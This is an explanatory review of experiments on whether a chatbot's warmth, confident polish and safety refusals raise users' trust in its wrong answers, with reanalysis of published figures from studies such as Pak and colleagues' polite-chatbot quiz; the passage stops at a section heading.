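# How tone and safety behaviour affect trust in the correctness of AI answers

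## What do trust, reliance and calibration mean here?

People who ask an AI chatbot a question often cannot check the answer, so they judge it by whether it is polite, sounds expert, or seems to come from a careful system. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers study how much these features affect what people believe. The best-controlled experiments keep an answer's content the same, vary how it is presented, and compare what people then think or do.

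For example, in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The right answer is Colombia, but the experiment's chatbot told some of them Venezuela. Some of these people read the answer in a neutral tone, while others read a version that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. The researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral text, because generating the warm answers from scratch might have changed the content as well.

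Two versions that were not in that experiment could be added. In one, the answer reads as if a professional botanist wrote it, with technical terms and no sign of doubt. The other uses the plain text again, but a minute earlier the same system refused to explain how to build a pipe bomb. All four versions give the same wrong answer, Venezuela. If people are randomly assigned to the versions and one group believes the answer more than another, then manner caused the difference.

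### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

From here on, trust means a person's belief or attitude that they can depend on a system's answers. Researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance means whether the person adopts, checks or rejects an answer.

The distinction between trust and reliance owes much to older research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that work in *Trust in automation* and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust a machine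 but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so is more trouble than doing the job by hand. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. Lee and See therefore wrote that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance.

People can also rely heavily on a source they trust little. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students who compared explanations of electrical engineering from human and AI sources. The students used AI constantly despite thinking poorly of it, and avoided asking their teaching assistants, whom they thought well of, for fear of looking incompetent. One called AI terrible at maths but still turned to it when stuck at two in the morning. These accounts show that some students do this because a chatbot is available at any hour and nobody is watching, but eight students describing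 their own habits cannot show how common it is.

*Why not both?* (2023) reports a larger gap between the two measures, from an experiment in which participants made predictions with a model's help and then scored both their trust and their reliance. When they switched to the model's answer, their reliance scores were 33% higher than on trials where they did not switch, but their trust scores were less than 6% higher. Agreement with the model was a poor measure of either. In 29% of the trials where person and model agreed, the person scored their reliance below 3 out of 7, presumably because they had reached the same answer on their own.

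An experimenter who measures only trust or only reliance can therefore draw the wrong conclusion. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on explainable AI, describes the link between them as probabilistic: people may say they trust a system but act as if they don't, and a researcher who sees only their behaviour may infer trust that isn't there. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for studies that measured whether people relied on AI *when they should*, based on what people did and not only on what they reported. They kept 22 of 729 search results. Much of the evidence on manner consists of ratings, and a higher rating for a courteous chatbot doesn't show that anyone relied on a wrong answer.

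### Trust that matches capability

Whether more trust is better depends on what the system can do. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability "calibration". They call trust that exceeds capability "overtrust". One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. They call trust that falls short of capability "distrust", as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

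A person's trust can be about right on average and still be of little use. Lee and See describe two other properties that matter. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. If someone trusts a system that is right 95% of the time barely more than one that is right 60% of the time, their trust has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the machine as a whole. With chatbots, specificity may be harder to achieve than resolution, because the same system can be reliable on capital cities and poor at ranking countries by number of plant species. A single level of trust in the chatbot will then be too low for the first kind of question and too high for the second.

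Lee and See also describe three grounds on which people trust a machine. Performance is how well it has done the job, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. People infer one from another, for instance that a machine is probably competent because its designers meant well. The pipe-bomb refusal is evidence about purpose, and perhaps about process, but it gives no direct evidence about performance on botany.

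In a narrower sense, calibration is the agreement between how confident a person or model is and how often they are right. If a user feels 80% sure of each of a hundred answers and eighty of them are correct, the user is well calibrated. The same idea applies to action, where reliance is miscalibrated if it does not follow the actual chance that an answer is right.

### Right and wrong answers, accepted and rejected

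Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, sets these out in a two-by-two grid. The grid below has the same layout, with percentages from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. The percentages cover only cases in which the person's first judgement differed from the AI's.

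| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance: 34% | Underreliance: 66% |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance: 20% | Appropriate rejection: 80% |

Such a grid shows two separate things about a person. *Sensitivity* is how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, which shows in the difference between the rows. These people accepted 34% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so they had some sensitivity but not much. *Response bias* is how ready they are to accept answers at all, which shows in the acceptance rates across both rows. Here both rates were fairly low, as people mostly stuck to their first opinion whatever the AI advised.

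If a friendlier tone raised both acceptance figures by about fifteen points, people would take more good advice and more bad advice without getting better at telling them apart. Such a change in response bias is not always harmful and can improve overall accuracy. The AI systems in Berger and colleagues' data were right 77% of the time, and people lost accuracy partly because they followed the advice too rarely. But most of those systems gave a label or a probability rather than holding a conversation, and the people using them had their own opinions to defend. Someone who asks a chatbot about plant biodiversity may have no opinion on it, and so may be less likely to resist wrong answers.

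Yazan and colleagues' data contain a real case of the pattern, and the feature that produced it was a trait of the users. Participants who trusted chatbots more in general were more likely to pick the chatbot's answer, including when it was wrong. They scored better than others on the questions where the chatbot was right and worse where it was wrong. Over all questions together, trust had no detectable relation to accuracy, because the experimenters had made half the answers wrong and the gains and losses cancelled out. That looks like a difference in response bias and not in sensitivity. (The trust questionnaire came after the task, so the chatbot's performance may have coloured the ratings.)

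The grid treats every answer as wholly right or wholly wrong, but Passi and colleagues point out that the output of generative AI is often partly right, or has no agreed correct version to check it against. The grid also classifies reliance by its outcome, which can depend on luck. Passi and colleagues relay an example from Fok and Weld in which a person who is right 60% of the time defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, on the one occasion when the system fails. The grid counts this as overreliance, though deferring was the sensible policy. This objection is hard to answer for a single decision but much weaker over many, because sensible policies show up in the totals, and experiments on manner compare totals.

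### What "manner" covers

Experiments have studied three groups of features. The first is courtesy and warmth, which includes praise for the question, sympathy, emojis and offers of further help. The chatbots used for comparison in these studies are seldom cold. For example, Yazan and colleagues compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one that participants still rated 4.78 out of 7 for warmth. The second group is confident, polished presentation, which includes assertive wording, technical vocabulary, tidy layout and the absence of hedges (phrases that signal doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but"). The third is safety behaviour, which includes refusing dangerous requests, adding warnings and filtering out offensive material.

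Commercial chatbots combine politeness, clear organisation and caution in the same reply. For example, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to "courteously decline" requests that it cannot safely fulfil even in part, give a brief reason and suggest constructive alternatives. A survey of users could not show which of these three qualities led them to trust the chatbot, which is the main reason to prefer experiments that change one feature at a time.

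An AI model's tone and safety behaviour come largely from training. A language model first learns to continue text. In preference training, human or AI raters then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. The first model learns to produce whatever raters tend to prefer, which can include a pleasant tone and an assured style as well as useful content. Harmlessness training uses the same method, but the raters compare answers for harm. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, workers deliberately tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with crimes, and marked the more harmful of two replies. Training on this material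 together with ordinary requests for help encouraged polite refusals. *Constitutional AI* (2022) later used an AI model to judge harm, guided by a written list of principles.

### Why a check for harm is not a check for truth

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) named helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as separate criteria for a good assistant. In later training, Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. They said they did not focus explicitly on truthfulness, because they expected other techniques to serve it better. They did tell workers on the helpfulness task to choose the more helpful *and honest* reply, but gave no such instruction for the harmlessness task.

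A safety rating need not measure correctness. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a rating prompt that has a judge model check whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, whether it aids a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". The answers "Venezuela" and "Colombia" both pass every check, even if only one is correct. The clause about modesty comes closest to addressing error, but it concerns how advice is phrased, so a wrong answer with a suitable caution would satisfy it.

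OpenAI's newer method keeps the same division. Yuan and colleagues score each reply to a safety-related prompt once for helpfulness and once for safety, then multiply the two scores, so a seriously unsafe reply scores zero however helpful it is. Safety here means compliance with a content policy. A factual mistake in a reply that complies with the policy can lower only the helpfulness score, and only if the model that assigns that score detects the mistake.

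Harm and falsehood overlap. A wrong drug dose is both false and harmful, and several of the harm classifications reviewed in *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) have a category for misinformation. A good harm check will therefore catch some errors, mainly dangerous or notorious ones, but most errors are neither. A user who sees a system refuse dangerous requests and concludes that it must be careful about other topics is inferring that a developer who invests in safety probably also invests in accuracy. That could be true, but it needs separate evidence because the refusals don't show it.

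### Two kinds of refusal

Some refusals are relevant to accuracy, depending on the reason for them. A system may decline because the answer could do harm (a harmlessness refusal) or because it lacks the information or is not sure (a knowledge refusal). Von Recum and colleagues call these "should not" and "cannot" refusals, and found that most earlier classifications had covered only "should not" refusals.

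If a chatbot declines the questions it would probably get wrong, the answers it does give are right more often than they would otherwise be. A user who has seen it decline then has some reason to trust its other answers, provided it declines the right questions. A harmlessness refusal doesn't give the user that reason, because it shows only that a request triggered a rule.

Knowledge refusals and harmlessness refusals can be hard to tell apart from their wording. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared them in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, using 213 sets of closely matched prompts. For example, a request for a phone number might name a person who does not exist, which calls for a knowledge refusal, or a real person whose number is private, which calls for a harmlessness refusal. Each had a near-identical partner that the model could properly answer.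 In six language models, the shift in internal activity from the answerable prompt to the refused one was similar for both kinds of refusal, with a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. A classifier trained to detect harmlessness refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals detected harmlessness refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above chance. Signs of the specific reason for refusing became prominent only in the models' later layers. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the researchers kept only prompts on which all six behaved as intended, so the results may differ for messier requests.

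Users see only the wording of a refusal, not this activity, and the wording may give no reason. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, needed a separate label for "generic" refusals, which cite neither missing evidence nor a safety concern. Someone who reads only "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" has to guess whether the system doesn't know the answer or its rules forbid giving one. The refusal helps them judge how far to trust the system's next answer only if the system didn't know.

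## Why would manner affect belief in an answer?

Praise for a question and a few emojis contain no information about plant biodiversity, but they might still make people more likely to believe that the answer is Venezuela. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for such an effect, mostly before chatbots existed and mostly from experiments in which people judged other people. Most of these explanations imply that a pleasing manner makes people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. A few imply that it changes how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

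### Social responses to computers

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people apply the social rules they use with each other to computers. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested this with the rule that people give a kinder assessment to someone who asks about their own performance than to a third party who asks about it. Participants worked through a lesson and a test on a computer, which then displayed a favourable evaluation of its own performance. A third of them rated the computer on the same machine, a third on a machine across the room and a third on paper. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings. The participants were experienced computer users, and they firmly denied that politeness had influenced their ratings.

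If chatbot users behave the same way, they will give a courteous system some of the goodwill they would give a courteous person, without being aware of it. But nobody in the experiment had to decide whether the computer was right, so it is evidence of politeness towards a machine, not of belief in its answers. The experiment also suggests a problem with trust ratings, because people who rate a chatbot while still in its chat window may be answering partly out of politeness to it.

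Later evidence is mixed. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) looked for a related effect with robots and did not find it. Heyselaar (2023) argues that the theory no longer applies to desktop computers. Chatbots may be different, because they have more of the features that Nass expected to trigger social responses, such as fluent language and replies that depend on what the user has just written. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2025) reports a near-replication of a 2019 experiment on brands' chatbots. Human-sounding wording still gave people a stronger sense of social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

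### Warmth and competence

Another theory is that people judge strangers on warmth, meaning how well-intentioned they seem, and competence, meaning how able they seem. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) proposed that stereotypes of social groups vary mainly in these two qualities. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) reviewed evidence that people judge individuals on them too, and judge warmth first. In the best-known experiment, from 1946, Solomon Asch gave students a list of someone's traits, such as "intelligent" and "skillful", and added "warm" for some students and "cold" for others. The intelligent person seemed wise to students who read "warm" and sly to those who read "cold".

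A warm chatbot should therefore seem well-meaning, but it is less clear whether it should also seem knowledgeable. People are somewhat more likely to see an individual as competent if they see that individual as warm, but they often see groups as having one trait without the other. For example, Americans tend to see older people as warm but not competent, and rich people as competent but cold. The theory doesn't settle whether users think of a chatbot as an individual or as one of a type.

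Fiske, Cuddy and Glick also say that people treat competent behaviour as strong evidence of ability, but friendly behaviour as only weak evidence of character. Even unpleasant people can be nice when it suits them, whereas someone without an ability can't produce behaviour that requires it. On this account, an answer that sounds expert should gain more trust than one that sounds kind. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, when they instructed a chatbot to show different levels of competence and warmth. Trust rose by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale between the lowest and highest levels of competence, and by 0.6 points for warmth. However, the instructions also changed the content of the answers, so some of the difference may reflect worse answers rather than a worse manner.

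### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when an overall impression of someone colours judgements of their particular qualities. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, but the usually cited experiment is in Nisbett and Wilson's *The Halo Effect* (1977). They filmed two interviews with the same Belgian lecturer, who was friendly and respectful of students in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Among 118 students, about half of those who saw the friendly version found his accent appealing, while the overwhelming majority of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. Ratings of his looks and mannerisms also differed between the two groups. Another 34 students watched with the sound off and rated his looks and mannerisms about the same in both versions, so visible differences between the films do not explain the shift.

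The students did not know this had happened. Those who saw the cold version even believed the reverse, that his accent and looks had made them dislike him. If the same is true of chatbots, asking users whether a friendly tone influenced them will not reveal much.

Judging an accent is very different from judging a factual claim. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* studied a somewhat closer case. Students who expected a lecturer to be warm thought him a more effective teacher, whether they believed he taught social psychology or physical education. A 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, came closer still. Male students marked an essay higher when they believed that an attractive woman had written it, even though they could read the whole essay. The gap was especially large when the essay was poor.

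If a pleasant manner helps bad answers more than good ones, it makes readers worse at telling them apart as well as more likely to accept an answer. One experiment on essay marks is weak evidence that this happens with chatbots, but it is a reason to test the effect of manner on both right and wrong answers.

### Ease of reading

Manner could also affect belief without any social response. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", some in colours that were easier to read against a white background and some in colours that were harder to read. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier-to-read ones more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded that people take ease of processing as a sign that a statement is true.

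*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists several things besides colour that make a statement easier to process, including legible handwriting, clear fonts, good sound quality and a familiar accent. A chatbot's clean layout and plain sentences might work the same way, which would raise belief in right and wrong answers alike. But colour had a small effect in the original experiment, about 0.13 standard deviations, while Dechêne and colleagues' meta-analysis of 70 studies put the effect of repeating a statement at 0.49. A chatbot that states its answer at the top and again at the bottom may raise belief more through the repetition than through the layout.

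People can also unlearn the link between ease and truth, at least in a laboratory. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, and found the link harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than from colour contrast. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, treat a text's ease as relative to what it is compared with. If so, a user who reads only smooth chatbot answers may stop noticing the smoothness, while someone who compares them with a badly written web page will still notice it.

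### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate estimates that were reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave extreme, overconfident ones. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Price and Stone attributed this to a "confidence heuristic", the mental shortcut of assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. If people apply the same shortcut to AI, they will accept an answer more readily when it contains no hedges, whether or not it is right.

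Confidence can make a source less credible once people see it make a mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues gave 48 students a trial transcript in which a witness was either certain or unsure. According to Jarrett's summary, *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one, unless the transcript showed that the witness had got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half, in which case they found the certain witness less credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) suggest that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they learn how the two are related in a particular source.

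Chatbot users often don't find out which answers were wrong. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 377 people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs with the help of an adviser, who was confident or unconfident and either always right or always wrong. Participants who learned after each photograph how accurate the advice had been gave their lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. Participants who got no such feedback moved on average 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's, regardless of whether the adviser was right.

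A third group could get feedback by giving up one ticket in a prize lottery. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. So confidence persuaded people and also made them less likely to check, even though checking would have exposed a bad adviser. If confident AI answers discourage checking in the same way, they will reduce sensitivity as well as raise acceptance.

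How a source expresses confidence may also matter. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, found that people who put their confidence into words lost standing after performing badly. People who showed it only through tone of voice and bearing were still regarded more highly than cautious people, unless their confidence was clearly about a specific claim that turned out to be false. Technical vocabulary and tidy formatting may have a similar effect in text, since they suggest competence without committing the system to any level of certainty. "I am 95% sure" is easier to hold against a chatbot than a well-organised list. The study was of people, so this is only a plausible extension of its findings.

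### Polish as evidence

Paying attention to manner is often reasonable, even though these experiments can make people look gullible. Human authors who write carefully have often been careful with the facts too. An invented example shows how much this should change a reader's belief.

Suppose that a reader gives an answer a 60% chance of being right before noticing how it looks. Suppose also that, among human authors, polish appears in 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Of 100 such answers, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. Polish appears in 48 of the right ones (80% of 60) and 16 of the wrong ones (40% of 40), which makes 64 polished answers in all. The chance that a polished answer is right is therefore

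48 / (48 + 16) = 75%.

The reader should raise their belief that an answer is right from 60% to 75% if it is polished. They should lower it to 33% if it is unpolished, because 12 of the 36 unpolished answers are right.

Now suppose that an AI model is also right 60% of the time but polishes every answer. All 100 answers look good and 60 of them are right, so polish doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, and confidence in each should stay at 60%. A reader who keeps the habit they learned from human authors will be 75% confident in every answer, which is 15 points too high.

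The reader also loses a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. With human authors, a reader who accepted only polished answers would accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. With the model, which polishes every answer, the same reader would accept them all. If the model instead polished 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, the reader could still be only 61% confident that a polished answer was right.

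Confident wording is useful evidence that an answer is right only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. The same condition applies to treating a system's refusals as evidence about its other answers. Readers can find out whether the condition holds only by checking some answers, and Sah and colleagues' results suggest that confident advice makes people less inclined to check.

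### Why politeness might lower belief

The opposite effect is also plausible, because courtesy may seem out of place coming from a machine. *Ph.D. candidate Elise Duffau co-authors article on voice assistant politeness*, UC Santa Cruz's account of a 2025 article, describes evidence that people's perception of politeness depends on what they are doing and on whether they think they are dealing with a person or an artificial agent. For example, a compliment that people enjoy in a game might annoy them in an answer about a drug dose.

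Courtesy may also make people suspicious. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a second experiment by the team that asked the biodiversity question, this time with an assistant that argued against experts' advice on a flood budget. Adding only warmth made the assistant less persuasive, though it did not detectably change people's decisions. The researchers suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, though they did not test the point about emojis. The warm answers were also easier to read, which alone would have been expected to make them more persuasive.

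Polite responses also take more effort to read, because a greeting and a closing offer add text around the answer. Irrelevant material can weaken the relevant material around it. Yazan and colleagues propose this as one reason why references to users' jobs and hobbies also made their assistant less persuasive.

If politeness only puts people off, they will reject more answers, both right and wrong. If it makes them suspicious enough to check, they may get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table lists what each explanation predicts for a reader who sees both kinds of answer.

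| Explanation | Response bias: readiness to accept answers | Sensitivity: telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Social responses to computers | Rises with courtesy | No change |
| Warmth and competence | Rises if warmth makes the system seem able; falls if it makes it seem less able | No change |
| Halo effect | Rises | Falls if poor answers gain most |
| Ease of reading | Rises slightly | No change |
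| Confidence heuristic | Rises with confidence | Falls if people check less |
| Polish as evidence | Rises for polished answers | Rises if polish is more common in right answers; no gain if it is everywhere |
| Politeness as odd, tiring or suspicious | Falls | Rises if people check more |

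## Do courtesy and warmth raise trust in wrong answers?

In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) had people diagnose aircraft engine faults with the help of an automated adviser, and varied its reliability and etiquette. People's performance and trust were about the same with a polite adviser that was right 60% of the time as with a rude one that was right 80% of the time. If chatbots worked the same way, people could trust a polite chatbot as much as a rude one that was much more accurate.

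This result may not carry over to chatbots, for several reasons. Only sixteen people took part. Parasuraman and Miller's definition of etiquette included polite wording, but also following established rules of communication and making few demands on the operator's attention. A system that breaks those rules makes the job harder, so some of the benefit may have come from fewer distractions rather than from goodwill. They also compared politeness with rudeness, and most people have never used a rude chatbot.

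### When rudeness increased reliance

In *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, Guyton (2021) followed up this work with 204 students and found nearly the opposite. Some students acted as taxi dispatchers and had ten seconds to pair the closest taxi and customer on a map. Others did the same task as battlefield commanders, pairing friendly and enemy units. An automated assistant either listed every possible pairing in random order or ranked the pairings from best to worst. With the ranked list, a student who trusted the assistant could take the top pairing. The assistant was right 60% of the time in some blocks of trials and 80% in others.

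Students saw a polite or rude message after each trial. The polite message was "great job, you matched the best pair, keep it up" for a correct answer, and an apology with encouragement for a wrong one. The rude message was only "correct answer" or "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare", in red.

With the ranked list, students who got rude messages chose correctly on 73.5% of trials, compared with 71% for those who got polite ones. They also reported relying on the assistant more (59.8 compared with 53, on a scale from 10 to 100). With the unsorted list, tone made no detectable difference to accuracy or reported reliance. In what appears to be the published version of the study, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), Guyton, Pak and Rovira concluded that bad etiquette can increase reliance on automation, and that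 this helped most when the automation was most capable.

One plausible reason is that the rude messages criticised the students, not the advice. Students who got these messages were less confident that they could manage without the assistant (62.8 against 66.7), and people who doubt themselves have more reason to rely on a machine. Their overall trust in the assistant was no higher. So the experiment shows that a machine can increase users' reliance on it by making them feel less able, rather than by making its answers more believable.

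The differences are also less certain than they look in the thesis. Guyton's tests appear to treat each student's blocks of trials as if they came from different people, which overstates the evidence. A gap of two and a half percentage points could easily shrink or vanish in an analysis that accounted for which blocks came from the same student.

### A polite chatbot that was sometimes wrong

Two of the same researchers then studied chatbots. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2024), in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave 196 students a hard 30-question multiple-choice quiz on subjects from physics to history. Of these, 76 worked alone, 68 had help from a neutral chatbot and 52 had help from a polite one. The simulated chatbot gave answers written in advance, including false answers to nine randomly chosen questions. Each false answer matched one of the question's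 four options.

To make the polite versions, the researchers had a commercial chatbot rewrite each neutral answer with "politeness markers", words or phrases that reduce the chance of offending the reader. The results were formal, with no emojis or compliments. For a question about who designed Hearst Castle in California, the polite version of the right answer began "With respect, Julia Morgan".

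Politeness did not raise trust ratings. Students rated the polite chatbot 5.69 on a ten-point scale and the neutral one 6.03, a difference that chance could easily explain. But students with the polite chatbot chose its false answers less often than students with the neutral one did. Pak and colleagues reported that the polite chatbot's users were slightly better at telling true answers from false ones and more cautious about accepting answers in general, though they called both effects modest.

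The published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports that students accepted true answers at a rate of 0.64 with the neutral chatbot and 0.62 with the polite one, and false answers at rates of 0.25 and 0.20. If students with the polite chatbot had accepted 62% of its 21 true answers and 20% of its nine false ones, they would have got about 13 questions right by accepting true answers, and at most about seven more by rejecting false answers and choosing the right option. That makes 20 out of 30, or 67%, but their reported average was 69%.

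The figures are consistent with each other if they are shares of all 30 questions. Students would then have accepted true answers on 62% of all questions (18.6 of the 21 true answers) and false answers on 20% (six of the nine). The paper also describes the figures in its results table as proportions of trials. Putting the published shares into the standard formulas reproduces the published sensitivity and bias scores almost exactly, so the researchers seem to have used shares of all questions where the formulas need separate rates for true and false answers.

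The table corrects for this. The recalculated rows are not Pak and colleagues' own figures, and they use group averages because the individual students' data were not available.

| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted (recalculated) | 91% | 89% |
| False answers accepted (recalculated) | 83% | 67% |
| All answers accepted (recalculated) | 89% | 82% |
| Sensitivity, A′ (published) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
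| Sensitivity, A′ (recalculated) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Bias, B″ (published) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Bias, B″ (recalculated) | −0.28 | −0.37 |

A′ runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for telling true from false perfectly. The recalculation gives both groups lower scores than the paper reported, but widens the gap between them from 0.01 to about 0.08. Students with the polite chatbot accepted about one and a half fewer of the nine false answers, which is more than a modest effect. The evidence for that difference is as strong as before (p < .001), because dividing every student's score by the same number does not change the test result. They also accepted slightly fewer true answers, but that difference was not statistically significant.

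The claim about caution is less well supported. B″ runs from −1 for someone very ready to accept answers to +1 for someone very reluctant. The published scores suggest that both groups leaned towards rejecting answers, but both accepted most of what they read. On the recalculated scores, the polite group appears readier to accept answers than the neutral group, although it accepted fewer. This happens because B″ also shifts with sensitivity. Another common measure, the criterion c, is −1.17 for the neutral group and −0.82 for the polite group, which suggests that the polite group was somewhat more cautious. The evidence that politeness made students more cautious therefore depends on the measure used, unlike the evidence that they discriminated better.

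None of this did much for their marks. Students with the polite chatbot gained about one extra question where the chatbot was wrong and lost about half a question where it was right. Their average was one percentage point higher than the neutral group's, and both groups scored slightly below the 70% that a student would have got by copying the chatbot every time. (Students without a chatbot averaged 39%.)

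### Did politeness make students pay attention?

Pak and colleagues suggest that the polite wording made students read more closely. Those students did rate the quiz as more mentally demanding (4.7 against 3.8). They may have found a courteous machine unusual, or the stiff phrasing may have taken more effort to read. The polite answers were also about eight to ten words longer.

The rewriting may also have weakened the false answers themselves. The neutral false answer about Hearst Castle credited an invented immigrant, Giancarlo Fabbroni, without any hedging. The polite version ended with the comment that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which a student could reasonably take as a sign of doubt. If the rewriting added such phrases mainly to false answers, students would be better at telling true answers from false ones even if courtesy itself had no effect. One example cannot show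 that this happened across all 30 rewritten false answers, but the researchers checked the rewriting by asking the chatbot which politeness markers it had used, which would not have caught the problem.

The students also learned after every question whether they had answered correctly, so they found out immediately if they had accepted a false answer from the chatbot. This gave them practice at spotting its mistakes that ordinary users seldom get, and attentive students would have benefited most. Without this feedback, polite wording would quite possibly have done nothing useful.

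### A warm chatbot and six hard questions

Yazan and colleagues' experiment with the biodiversity question used a much friendlier style, and its results suggest the opposite. Each of the 199 participants answered six questions with either the warm or the neutral chatbot, which gave three right answers and three wrong ones. They could also search the web or consult other AI systems.

People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing (estimated effect 0.72 in log-odds, p = .030). Someone with an even chance of accepting the wrong answer "Venezuela" from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

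Yazan and colleagues estimated nearly the same effect of warmth for right answers as for wrong ones. The estimate for right answers was 0.66 (p = .057), which would turn an even chance into 66%. It fell just outside the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the estimate for wrong answers fell just inside, but the difference between the two is tiny compared with the uncertainty in each, which was about 0.34. The researchers nevertheless concluded that warmth matters specifically when the chatbot is wrong. They reasoned that a wrong answer often conflicts with what people find elsewhere, which leaves them uncertain, and that a warm tone then tips them towards believing the chatbot.

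The two estimates seem to reflect the same effect, in which warmth makes people more ready to agree with whatever the chatbot tells them. This is a change in response bias, which most psychological theories about warmth would predict. If warmth had a specific effect on trust in wrong answers, the two estimates should differ.

Warmth hardly changed overall accuracy (0.18, p = .225) because extra agreement helps on the three questions the chatbot got right and hurts on the three it got wrong. Accuracy fell on the questions it got wrong, but the change was not statistically significant (−0.29, p = .347). Rejecting the chatbot's answer on those questions does not guarantee a correct one, since a person who rejects "Venezuela" can still choose one of the other two wrong options.

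The effect itself is uncertain, though. Yazan and colleagues estimated the effect of warmth in five models of agreement and accuracy, and it was statistically significant in only one. When they pooled agreement with right and wrong answers, the estimate was 0.47 (p = .077). They also adjusted for participants' trust in chatbots and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, but participants gave both ratings after reading the answers. If warmth changed the ratings, the adjustment would have removed or distorted part of its effect.

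When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth. Three counted it in the chatbot's favour and four against it, including one who complained that the chatbot was often wrong despite being so cheerful. So few mentions would fit the older finding that people are poor judges of what influences them, but could also mean that the tone had little influence on most participants.

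### Who checked the answers

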